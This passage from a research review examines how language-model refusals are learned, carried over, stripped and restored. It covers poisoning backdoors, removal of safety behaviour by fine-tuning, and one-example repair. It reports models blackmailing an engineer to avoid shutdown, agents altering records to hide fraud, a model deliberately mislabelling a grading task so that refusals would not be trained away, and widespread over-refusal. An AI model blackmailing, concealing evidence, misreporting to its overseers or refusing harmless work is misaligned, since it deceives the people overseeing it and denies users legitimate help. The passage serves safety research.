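If every possible setting of the weights counted as a separate candidate rule, the bound would call for about 22 times as many examples for a model of 13 billion parameters as for one of 600 million. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found no such increase for one simple behavior. They pretrained models across this range of sizes on data that included a fixed number of documents meant to make the model write gibberish after a particular phrase. The behavior appeared at every size with 250 of these documents, but not with 100.

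The larger models also trained on more ordinary text, so the planted documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens for the largest model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Either way, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much the training data leaves open about what a model learns.

The result doesn't transfer directly to refusals. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an assistant to fulfil harmful requests in response to a hidden phrase, and again the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the data. But those experiments varied the amount of ordinary data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples for Llama 3.1 8B, and didn't compare models of different sizes. They also don't show whether more complex behaviors need more examples.

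The number of examples needed may stay nearly constant only for specific behaviors. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how corrupted data harms a model's general ability to predict clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power law with the corrupted share of the data, and larger models were more sensitive to it. A fixed number of documents can thus be enough to teach a model one response to one phrase, while its overall quality depends on the corrupted share.

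Evidence from safety tuning suggests that larger models don't need more examples. OpenAI's 80 questions and answers on sensitive topics improved the largest GPT-3 models most. After training on STAR-1's 1,000 examples, the 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses less often than any of the smaller ones. But neither study measured the smallest sufficient number of examples for each model size, and the larger models trained on STAR-1 were already safer before that training.

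Factors other than model size also matter, since adapter training that greatly weakened the refusals of Llama 3.1 8B barely changed the similarly sized Gemma 2 9B.

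## Whether training on a few cases carries over to unseen kinds of harm

If refusals depend on a few abstract distinctions, a model that learns to refuse help with fraud should also begin to refuse help with weapons. A model that learned a separate rule for each kind of harm would keep answering questions about weapons. Cross-category transfer is therefore the most direct test of the few-categories reading. A failure to transfer would be strong evidence against the reading, but a success would be weaker evidence for it, because many separate rules that feed a single decision to refuse could also produce transfer, as in the invented model with 1,000 rules.

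### What a clean test requires

An ideal experiment would start with a model that nobody has trained to refuse. Researchers would train it on a few hundred examples from one harm category and test it on harmful requests from another. They would first delete any training example that fits both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. A comparison model, trained on the same number of examples drawn from all categories, would show how much it helps to include the held-out category in training. Researchers would repeat this with many pairs of categories, since the result could depend on how similar the two are. Fraud, for example, is closer to identity theft than to self-harm.

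They would also measure over-refusal on harmless requests that resemble the held-out ones. Let $R_{\text{harm}}$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $R_{\text{safe}}$ the share of harmless look-alikes it refuses. The gap between their log-odds measures how well the model separates the two:

$$D = \ln\frac{R_{\text{harm}}}{1-R_{\text{harm}}} - \ln\frac{R_{\text{safe}}}{1-R_{\text{safe}}}$$

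In the formula for the two invented models, recognizing harm adds 8 to the score and $b$ is the general tendency to refuse, so $D$ is 8 for any value of $b$. Raising $b$ from −4 to 1 makes the model refuse nearly every harmful request, but it also raises refusals of harmless ones from 2% to 73%. If both refusal rates go up and $D$ doesn't, the model has become more cautious without getting better at recognizing harm.

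### Five hundred examples from one category

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) come close to this design in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They trained the base model Mistral 7B on general instructions until it was helpful but gave harmful responses to 92% of 240 test requests. They then fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary examples and 500 safety examples. The safety examples covered many kinds of harm for some copies, only harassment for others, and only illegal acts for a third set. The researchers excluded harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation.

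A larger model wrote the safe responses by revising harmful ones to fit a constitution, here a list of ten principles. Three of the four constitutions came from ethical theories that put virtue, duty or consequences first, and the fourth made the assistant subordinate to humans. The table gives harmful-response rates on the two held-out categories, averaged over five responses per request.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological harm: broad training | Harassment only | Misinformation: broad training | Illegal acts only |
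|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 97.6% | 97.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Virtue | 8.6% | 44.3% | 4.1% | 13.3% |
| Duty | 7.6% | 36.7% | 3.0% | 15.2% |
| Consequences | 13.8% | 31.9% | 5.2% | 24.4% |
| Subordinate | 10.5% | 44.3% | 24.1% | 28.9% |

Training on harassment examples alone produced about two-thirds as much improvement on chemical and biological harm as broad training did, and training on examples of illegal acts produced about 86% as much improvement on misinformation. A few hundred examples from one category can therefore change a model's behavior well outside that category, which would be surprising if the model handled each kind of harm separately.

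Refusals became less reliable as the requests moved away from the training data. The copies trained on harassment gave harmful responses to between 1% and 17% of new harassment requests, but still did so for between 32% and 44% of the chemical and biological requests. This suggests that the model had not learned a single distinction between harmful and harmless, which should have made the narrow and broad copies about equally safe.

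The reasons given in the training responses also affected transfer. With broad training, the copy trained on duty-based reasons and the copy trained on consequence-based reasons were about equally safe on misinformation. When misinformation was missing from the data, the duty-based copy did clearly better, although both had trained on the same requests.

The examples even changed the models' stated moral views. Del Pinal and colleagues asked each copy whether it would endorse various ethical statements. Before safety tuning, the model's answers agreed with duty-based ethics 63% of the time. After tuning on harassment examples, the figure was 96% for the copy trained on duty-based responses and 32% for the copy trained on consequence-based ones. The selection reading predicts this kind of spread, since the examples point to a character with a certain outlook. A simpler explanation is that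 the models picked up the vocabulary of the training responses, which often state their principles outright.

The experiment covers only two pairs of categories and one older model, with 42 and 54 held-out requests. The chemical and biological set includes a request as mild as where to buy party drugs, which a model would refuse if it had simply learned to refuse anything illegal. The harm test contains only harmful requests, so its scores don't measure whether the models also refused harmless ones.

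### More refusal without better judgment

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse political manipulation, using about 40,000 harmful political requests, far more than a few examples. The training appeared to transfer almost perfectly to other kinds of harm, with the average rate of unsafe responses on three general tests falling from 26.3% to 0.14%, but the model also went from refusing 2% of the harmless requests in XSTest to refusing 74%.

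If every response that isn't unsafe counts as a refusal, $D$ rose only from about 4.9 to 5.5. The log-odds of refusing rose by 5.5 for harmful requests and by 4.9 for harmless ones, so about nine-tenths of the apparent transfer could be greater general caution. This calculation is rough because some safe responses aren't refusals and a rate as low as 0.14% is hard to measure precisely. López-Ávila and colleagues conclude that the safety gain can't be separated from the rise in false refusals.

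They had more success when they added pairs of requests on the same political subject, one harmful and one harmless, to the training data. In new pairs, refusals of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. $D$ rose from about 3.1 to 5.1, so the model got better at telling the two apart. Examples of what to refuse had not been enough to teach it which requests to answer.

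Small safety datasets have the same problem. Fu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on Wang and colleagues' STAR-1 examples. The model refused every explicit harmful request but was less reliable when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments. Training raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests from 1.6% to 36.4%. A model trained with a second safety method also missed some harmful requests, and it refused 41.2% of the harmless ones.

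The training procedure also affects transfer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* examined categories that each made up less than 5% of the training requests. Malware and cyberattacks accounted for 2.1% of training requests but 11.8% of test requests, and staged training lowered the harmful-response rate in that category from 24.2% to 3.8%. This is not a clean test of transfer, because malware wasn't fully held out of training. Still, weak performance on a thinly covered category can result from the training procedure and isn't necessarily evidence that the model lacks a general concept of harm.

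### How the wording of refusals limits what a model learns

Some false refusals come from the form of the training responses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. Bianchi and colleagues had found severe over-refusal with larger amounts. A typical safe response in this data opens with a stock sentence such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explains why. Kim and Kim kept the requests the same and trained separate versions on the stock sentence, the explanation, or both.

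The table shows how often two of the models complied with harmless requests from XSTest that sound harmful.

| Training responses | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and explanation | 39% | 49% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 56% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 83% |

After training on both the stock refusal sentence and the explanation, the Llama model refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. After training on explanations alone, it gave instructions for the balloon and still declined to help blow up a house. This is probably because the stock sentence fits every harmful request, so a model can learn to use it whenever it sees alarming words. To write an explanation that fits, the model has to consider what the user is asking for.

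The explanations made the models slightly less safe. Llama's compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. $D$ rose from 3.4 to 4.8 with the first test, but only to 3.6 with the second. On four tests with adversarial requests, the versions trained with and without the stock sentence were about equally safe.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested what models react to in harmful training requests by removing the harmful parts, which left fragments such as a harmless event or a plea for help. Safety-tuned models refused many of these fragments, but did so less often as rewording made the fragments less similar to the original requests. The models had evidently learned to associate refusal with harmless features that happened to appear in the harmful data.

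Success on new harmful requests can be misleading. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on ordinary requests and answers mixed with harmful requests that all received the same response. That response was a standard refusal in one version and an unrelated sentence in another. Within about 100 gradient steps, the models in both versions gave their fixed response almost word for word to harmful requests they hadn't seen. A model can therefore learn to attach nearly any response to a certain kind of request, and giving that response to new requests doesn't show whether it recognizes them by harm or by wording. The new requests also came from the same collection as the training requests, which makes them a weaker test than requests from a category of harm left out of training.

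### Removal from a single prompt

Training on a few cases has carried over very broadly in experiments that remove safety behavior. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Cai and colleagues reported in *GRP-Obliteration* that training on a single prompt changed the safety behavior of each of 15 language models. One model's harmful-response rate rose from 13% to 93% across a benchmark of 44 categories. Microsoft cautions in its summary that safety tuning still reduces harmful output in many real deployments.

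The researchers also had another model rate how harmful 100 requests were, from 0 to 9, before and after the training. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. It rated 93% of the requests as less harmful after the training and only 3% as more harmful, and the drop appeared across categories. Russinovich and colleagues take this as a sign that the training altered a shared notion of harm, rather than many separate habits of refusing.

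That would be good evidence for the few-categories reading and against the idea that removal only lowers a general tendency to refuse. But the ratings are also model output, so training that makes a model more permissive could change them without changing what the model recognizes internally. With an average of almost 6 out of 9, the changed model still rated most of these requests as fairly harmful. The ratings fell much less than the refusals did, although the two results come from different models.

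*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that different kinds of harm share internal mechanisms. The researchers set to zero the weights that contribute most to harmful answers but little to ordinary ones, only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights. When they chose the weights using a single category, such as malware, harmful answers also became much rarer in unrelated categories, such as hate speech. They had removed overlapping requests beforehand, as the ideal experiment requires.

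However, this separation between harmful and ordinary answers was much weaker in base models. In the Olmo 3 family, it grew gradually during assistant training, especially once training began to use preferences between responses. Orgad and colleagues conclude that safety tuning reorganizes how a model produces harmful content. Some of the unity among harm categories may therefore result from safety tuning, whereas on the few-categories reading the base model already has it. Very broad removal from a finished assistant doesn't show which account is right, because the assistant has already been through that tuning.

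### Reasons carry further than demonstrations

A new situation can differ from the training data in setting as well as subject. A model that refuses harmful requests in conversation may behave differently as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself with tools such as email. Anthropic found this problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

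In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of correcting misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4. Their three tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and at first it misbehaved in 22% of runs. They began with the obvious remedy, training it on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. This only reduced misbehavior to 15%.

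The researchers then generated responses in which the assistant also explained its choice in terms of its ethics and values. Training on these brought the rate down to about 3%. The assistant did the right thing in both datasets, so the improvement seems to have come from the stated reasons. Differences in dataset size don't explain it, because the results were similar when several of the datasets had exactly 8,000 transcripts each.

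With about 85 million tokens of transcripts that included reasons, the rate fell to about 1%. A very different dataset did equally well with only 3 million tokens. In it, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas they face, and the assistant never has to act. The model trained on it also scored better on a wider assessment of misbehavior than the models trained on scenarios close to the tests. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final step that rewrote each response to fit the document describing Claude's intended character, the model misbehaved in 19% of runs.

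The experiment shows that text with little surface resemblance to a test can change behavior on that test more efficiently than near-copies of it, as we would expect if the model was learning something abstract. It doesn't show that a handful of examples is enough. The three million tokens of advice are about four times the length of LIMA's 1,000 examples, and Claude Sonnet 4 had already been through extensive safety tuning, so the advice may have extended principles it had partly learned.

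Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original failure fits the selection reading. Nearly all the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of conversations without tools. They think that in situations this training didn't cover, the model behaved like the AIs in stories from its pretraining data. In one of their scenarios, the model behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude. Training on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehavior, even though the stories weren't written to resemble the tests.

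### Identical examples, different lessons

A small set of examples often fits several general rules, so something other than the examples has to determine which rule the model learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show this with an experiment on cheese. They trained two copies of a Llama base model on different sets of documents about an assistant's values. One set attributed the assistant's taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and the other to a fondness for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant prefers, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

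The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed these preferences less strongly, so both stages contributed.

The earlier formula for updating the odds between characters describes this well. A thrifty character and a patriotic one would give the same answers about cheese, so each example has a likelihood ratio of about one and barely changes the odds. The documents had already made one character more probable, and the fine-tuning made the model behave like that character.

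The same method works for behavior more relevant to safety. Li and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents that explained why an AI shouldn't cause harm to preserve itself, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations. In agent scenarios unlike those conversations, misbehavior fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to these reductions. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data to reach a similar result.

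For the few-categories reading, this means that the categories depend on the text a model has trained on, and that a developer can add to them or change which one a set of examples brings out. A low number of examples can also understate how much training was needed. The fine-tuning examples were few partly because the model had already done most of its learning from the documents, which ran to 41 million tokens. Ordinary pretraining may likewise reduce the number of examples needed for familiar kinds of harm.

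The documents may help less with enough fine-tuning. Given large amounts of fine-tuning data with written reasoning, one of the Qwen models did about as well without the documents as with them, although both versions were then so close to zero misbehavior that the tests could no longer measure a difference.

### Familiar harms in unfamiliar situations

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the safety behavior of leading models extends to work as agents. In one simulated case, the agent works on the laptop of a founder who is closing a company and has moved $35,000 to a personal account. The founder asks for small office tasks, including cleaning up the file that records the transfer. The researchers ran the case 20 times per model and counted the runs in which the agent altered company records in ways that could hide evidence.

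DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19 and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Opus 4.8 did so once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. These counts are rough. For example, 13 runs out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%. The researchers warn against using the results to rank models because they searched for scenarios that cause failures and adjusted them against particular models.

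Fraud appears in most lists of prohibited uses, so it is hardly an unseen category. Here, unusually, the harm emerged from a series of routine tasks, and GPT-5.5 responded inconsistently. In one run, it replaced the line showing the payment but refused to rewrite the minutes of a board meeting. In another, it recognized that the founder's figures would mislead investors and declined to send them. The model could tell harmful requests from routine ones but didn't do so reliably, much like the models that miss a harmful aim when the user doesn't state it.

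A value can also carry over too far. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. That AI had refused, on ethical grounds, to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. When told that a truthful label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When the prompt reversed this consequence, the rate was 16.7%. The model seems to have applied its objection to surveillance in a grading task, where it needed to report accurately or decline. This error is more elaborate than over-refusal, but both involve applying a sound objection where it doesn't belong.

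The simulations show that covering a harm category in conversation doesn't guarantee the same behavior when the harm takes another form. They don't measure how well training on a few examples carries over to other kinds of harm, because these models have had far more safety training than any small dataset provides, and the simulations don't show which part of it was responsible for their behavior.

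### Whether the imbalance favors one reading

Removing refusals seems to affect nearly every kind of harm at once, while instilling them gives uneven results. The thin-layer reading can explain the broad effect of removal, because damage to a single layer would affect every refusal that passes through it. But the same layer should also make refusals easy to instill for every kind of harm. This holds if we look only at harmful requests, since training on political manipulation nearly eliminated unsafe responses on general tests.

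Much of the imbalance comes from how researchers define success. A removal experiment succeeds if the model fulfils more harmful requests, so lowering its general tendency to refuse is enough. Safety tuning has to make the model refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones that look similar. Raising the general tendency to refuse doesn't achieve this, because the model then also refuses to explain harmless things, such as how to blow up a balloon. For a fair comparison, a removal experiment would have to change one kind of refusal and leave all the others intact.

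Fine-tuning also removes safety behavior somewhat unevenly across kinds of harm. In the 2023 experiments, harmless fine-tuning weakened refusals more for malware and fraud than for other categories. When Russinovich and colleagues weakened an image generator's safeguards, the change carried over to other kinds of harm much less well than in language models. They suggest that language models learn to produce nearly all kinds of harmful text in pretraining, so removing refusals is enough to expose it, while the image generator may never have learned to produce some harmful content. If so, removal carries over only to harms a model is already able to produce, as the selection reading predicts.

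## What remains in a model after its safety behavior is stripped

A model that has stopped refusing may have lost what it learned in safety tuning, or may retain it but no longer act on it. The harmful-response rate can be the same in both cases, but the amount of training needed to restore refusals should differ.

### How relearning tests work

Researchers use the same idea to check unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget particular material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) defines unlearning as successful if the model behaves like one retrained from scratch without that material. Ordinary questions may not reveal what the model retains. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), a 6-billion-parameter model's score on the targeted material fell from 78.9 to almost zero after unlearning, and neither rephrased questions nor five examples in the prompt raised it. Training the model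 again brought the score back to 78.2.

For safety behavior, the comparison comes down to a ratio:

$$R = \frac{n_{\text{untuned}}}{n_{\text{stripped}}}$$

Here $n_{\text{stripped}}$ is the number of safety examples a stripped model needs to reach some low rate of harmful responses, and $n_{\text{untuned}}$ is the number needed by a similar model that never had safety tuning. If removal erased everything, $R$ should be about 1. If the stripped model needs one example and the untuned model needs 500, something survived the removal. A small $n_{\text{stripped}}$ alone is weak evidence of this, because the untuned model might need just as few.

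Tests on unlearning show how much it matters to compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the forgotten data. *UNO* (2025) gave both kinds of image generator 20 examples of the forgotten class. Every unlearned model recovered more of the class than the retrained one when the images were faces, but less when they were handwritten digits.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that relearning tends to take fewer examples when their format matches that of the unlearning data. A model that fails to relearn hasn't necessarily forgotten. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), models regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy after unlearning with two methods that mostly spared their general behavior, while models whose general behavior had collapsed regained little.

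### Recovery from one safe example

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several assistants on 100 harmful examples. To re-align each damaged model, they then trained it on the smallest possible dataset, a single harmful request paired with a refusal. They made ten passes over this example, for a total of ten gradient steps.

They chose the example from 256 candidates in 11 harm categories, with refusals written by a Llama 2 assistant. The selection procedure favored examples that would bring the model's responses to harmful requests close to the original assistant's without changing its responses on ordinary tasks. The table gives harmful-response rates on the 330 test requests that Qi and colleagues wrote in 2023.

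| Model | Original assistant | After 100 harmful examples | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One safe example was about as effective after fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples as after 100, bringing the harmful-response rates down to 0.0%, 17.0% and 10.6%. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 96.4% to 0.0% with ten examples, the minimum OpenAI's service accepts. The repair also preserved other skills. A Llama model trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples kept its 84.7% accuracy while its harmful-response rate fell from 93.6% to zero.

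Mistral and Qwen returned to roughly their original failure rates, and the order of the three models stayed the same. This is more informative than Llama's perfect score, because all three rates should have ended near zero if the example had simply taught the models to refuse. In the invented models described earlier, this pattern appears when training restores the general tendency to refuse, $b$, and the score for recognizing harm, $s(x)$, was never damaged, so a model misses about as many harmful requests as it did before. All three rates ended slightly lower than they began (by 24 requests out of 330 for Mistral), so the repair may have made the models a little more cautious than the originals. A closer test would check whether each repaired model fails on the same requests as its original.

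Re-alignment with larger, ready-made datasets has been less reliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues, whose removal experiments on four open models appear above, also tried to restore the lost safety but recovered only part of it, often with a slight loss of usefulness. One safety dataset worked much better than another, and further training of models with strong safeguards sometimes made them less safe.

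### Over-refusal, selection and the missing control

Zhang, He and colleagues did not use a test of over-refusal. The repaired models still wrote database queries and solved mathematics problems, so they weren't refusing everything, but these tasks do not resemble harmful requests. The refusal used in the repair opens with a stock apology, and Kim and Kim traced many false refusals to sentences of that kind. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* that training on repetitive refusals often makes a model decline harmless requests, and the repair repeats a single refusal ten times. In a variant of the repair that moved the weights directly along the safety example's gradient, the model began to refuse many harmless requests once the update exceeded about 1.2 times the standard strength. A repair only slightly stronger than one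 that fully restores safety may therefore cause over-refusal.

Careful selection of the example seems to matter less. On a damaged Llama 2 assistant with a harmful-response rate of 95.2%, Zhang, He and colleagues also tried one example from each of the 11 harm categories. The rate fell to between 0.6% and 16.4%, with an average of about 7%. Three examples with more general wording lowered it to 0.3% or less. Every example greatly reduced the rate, though none was chosen at random.

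One of the category examples declines to give personal financial advice in reply to an ordinary question about savings. Training on it still lowered the rate of harmful responses to 15.2% across the whole test. The example is very unlikely to have taught the model why malware is harmful. More likely, it restored a general readiness to refuse, and the model could already recognize which requests were harmful. Because the example trains the model to refuse a fairly innocent question, it also shows why a test of over-refusal is needed.

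The larger gap is that Zhang, He and colleagues didn't give their single example to a base model, so $n_{\text{untuned}}$ is unknown. Other experiments suggest that it is large. Starting from base models, Bianchi and colleagues needed 500 to 1,000 safety examples to improve safety substantially. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, trained Llama 2 base models on the LIMA dataset, which contains 13 refusals among 1,000 examples. The 7-billion-parameter model then gave harmful responses to 84% of requests, up from 66%, and the 13-billion-parameter model to 82%, up from 80%. But both experiments mixed the refusals with many helpful answers, which push the model toward complying, while a training set of one refusal repeated ten times contains no such answers.

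There are also reasons to think a base model might need very few examples. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that some base models already decline some harmful requests. In two of them, refusal depended on the same direction in the model's internal activity as in the finished assistant. The oldest model tested, LLaMA 1, was an exception, possibly because its training data predates ChatGPT and so contains none of its refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues also found that a Llama 2 base model rarely gives a harmful response once its answer opens with a refusal. If a single repeated example can teach a base model to open with a refusal, a stripped model's recovery from one example is little evidence of what safety tuning left behind.

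The best comparison for a stripped assistant would be one that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse, like the one Del Pinal and colleagues built from Mistral 7B. A base model differs from a stripped assistant in more than safety, because it hasn't learned to answer requests.

### Why one example might be enough

Zhang, He and colleagues explain the quick recovery by the shape of the safety gradient, the change to the weights that would most efficiently make the refusal more probable. For each weight matrix, they split this gradient into independent directions with strengths $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ and computed the share that the strongest $k$ directions hold:

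$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2}$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, 20 directions out of thousands hold 92% of the gradient by this measure, and the figures for the other three open models range from 86% to 95%. Moving the weights along about 20 directions was also enough to restore refusals. Zhang, He and colleagues prove that if the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, the number of gradient steps needed depends on the number of those directions, not on the size of the model. Consistent with this, damaged Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes.

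Low dimensionality is weaker evidence than it seems, because any short example produces it. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term per token:

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t h_t^{\top}$$

Here $h_t$ is the input to the matrix at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ measures how the loss changes with the matrix's output at that token. An example with $T$ tokens therefore can't produce more than $T$ directions, whatever its content. The gradients of single general examples also overlap heavily with the average gradient of all 256 candidates, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Different refusals seem to push the model in much the same direction, which would explain why one can stand in for the rest, though some of the overlap may come from their similar wording.

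Zhang, He and colleagues also state that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training, but they report no direct measurement of this. Some opposition is unavoidable. If a response could open in only two ways, with a refusal of probability $p_r$ or with compliance of probability $p_c = 1 - p_r$, the two gradients would satisfy

$$\nabla \log p_c = -\frac{p_r}{p_c} \nabla \log p_r$$

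They would point in exactly opposite directions in any model, including one with no safety tuning. The opposition helps explain why a refusal can undo harmful training quickly, but it isn't a sign that earlier safety tuning survived.

### How much a change at the output can do

A model's last step, the output layer, turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues tested how much of alignment they could reproduce by changing only this layer. They froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained a correction to the output layer so that the model's next-token probabilities would match those of the finished assistant.

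| Llama 2 7B | Harmful responses | Mathematics | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Base model with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Finished assistant | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

Across the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the correction captured all of the gain in safety, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% in mathematics. The corrected model made arithmetic mistakes that the finished assistant avoided, which fits the idea that calculation depends on earlier layers.

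The corrected model still answered mathematics problems, so it wasn't refusing everything. The base model's internal state must already have contained enough information to distinguish blatantly harmful requests from ordinary ones, and the new output layer only had to connect this information to a refusal. Reattaching the same kind of correction to an assistant that had lost its safety behavior recovered 88% of the alignment effect without lowering the assistant's score on a general knowledge test.

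Much of what a stripped model needs to refuse may come from pretraining, so finding it in the model doesn't show that the effects of safety tuning survived. But the test used plainly harmful requests, and a simple correction at the output may work less well when the harm is only implied.

### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

Studies seem to contradict each other about where in a model safety tuning is located. If it occupied a small, separate part, researchers could look there directly for what remains after the safety behavior is stripped.

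In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models to be helpful and then to be safe. They ranked neurons, the individual units inside each layer, by how much their activity differed between the two versions. They then copied the activity of the top 20,000 neurons, 3% to 6% of the total, from the safe version into the helpful one, which recovered more than 90% of the safe version's safety performance. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons had no effect. Copying the top neurons' activity also improved safety on three other sets of harmful requests.

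Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for directions in the weights that were specific to safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they identified the directions in which alignment had moved the weights most. Later harmful training and later training in mathematics both had more effect along these directions than along random ones. This suggests that the directions are not specific to safety, since harmful training should have depended on them more than mathematics training did if they were.

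In one experiment, a model was fine-tuned on mathematics data mixed with harmful examples, and the main alignment directions were then deleted from the resulting weight change. The deletion reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together. The weight change from harmful training also overlapped more with the change from useful training than with the reverse of the change from alignment.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found a small set of neurons that is enough to produce safe behavior, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no set of directions that serves safety alone. These results are compatible because neurons that are enough for safety can also serve other purposes. The neuron study reports that the key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap heavily, and that each behavior needs a different pattern of activity from them.

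Differences in method add to the apparent conflict. Chen, Wang and colleagues used training that only rescales neuron activity, so any change had to appear in that activity. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how far the weights had moved along them, which could miss a small change with a large effect on refusals. Orgad and colleagues traced harmful answers to a tiny share of the weights, but they were looking for what produces such answers, not for what stops them.

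The overlap between safety and helpfulness might help explain why refusals return so easily. Harmful fine-tuning that leaves a model useful can't do much damage to the parts that both refusals and useful answers rely on.

### Failed routing after ordinary fine-tuning

In September 2026, Guo, Chen and colleagues proposed in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that safety tuning teaches a model to route an internal signal of harm to a refusal, and that later fine-tuning disrupts the routing but leaves the signal in place. After they fine-tuned all the weights of two assistants on 100 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B's harmful-response rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

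Researchers decoded the model's state after each layer as if that layer were the last, and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin an answer. In the damaged Llama model, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the answer score rose earlier and higher, so the model complied. This is fairly direct evidence that some tendency to refuse was still present but was outweighed.

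Guo and colleagues then copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one at the first position of the response. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. That figure is weak evidence that the failure occurs in the late layers, because the final layer's state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it should transfer nearly any difference between two models. Copying earlier layers had less effect, which is better evidence.

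Refusals also became more sensitive to small changes in the weights after the harmless fine-tuning. Peak sensitivity in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times as high as before for refusals, but only about 1.2 times as high for science questions in a comparison model. Part of this contrast may result from the damage. The measure uses gradients, which grow when a model gives the target response a low probability, and the damaged model gave refusals a low probability by definition.

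After training on 100 harmless examples had weakened a model's safety behavior, ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0%. After training on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. Starting the response with a refusal, with no further training, lowered the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version with much more safety training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that safety-related knowledge remains, since a fixed opening adds no knowledge. But starting with a refusal also works on base models, so the knowledge may not have come from safety tuning.

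The damage extended beyond routing. Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 harmless examples, which suggests the training was unusually forceful. In two of the eight recoveries with reported test scores, accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by more than ten points.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites several studies to support the view that a model can stop refusing without losing its information about harm. But removing refusals may also change that information. After Russinovich and colleagues removed one model's refusals with a single prompt, the model also rated harmful requests as somewhat less harmful. If those ratings reflect the model's information about harm, deliberately removing refusals may change more inside a model than harmless fine-tuning does.

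### Restoring safety in reasoning models

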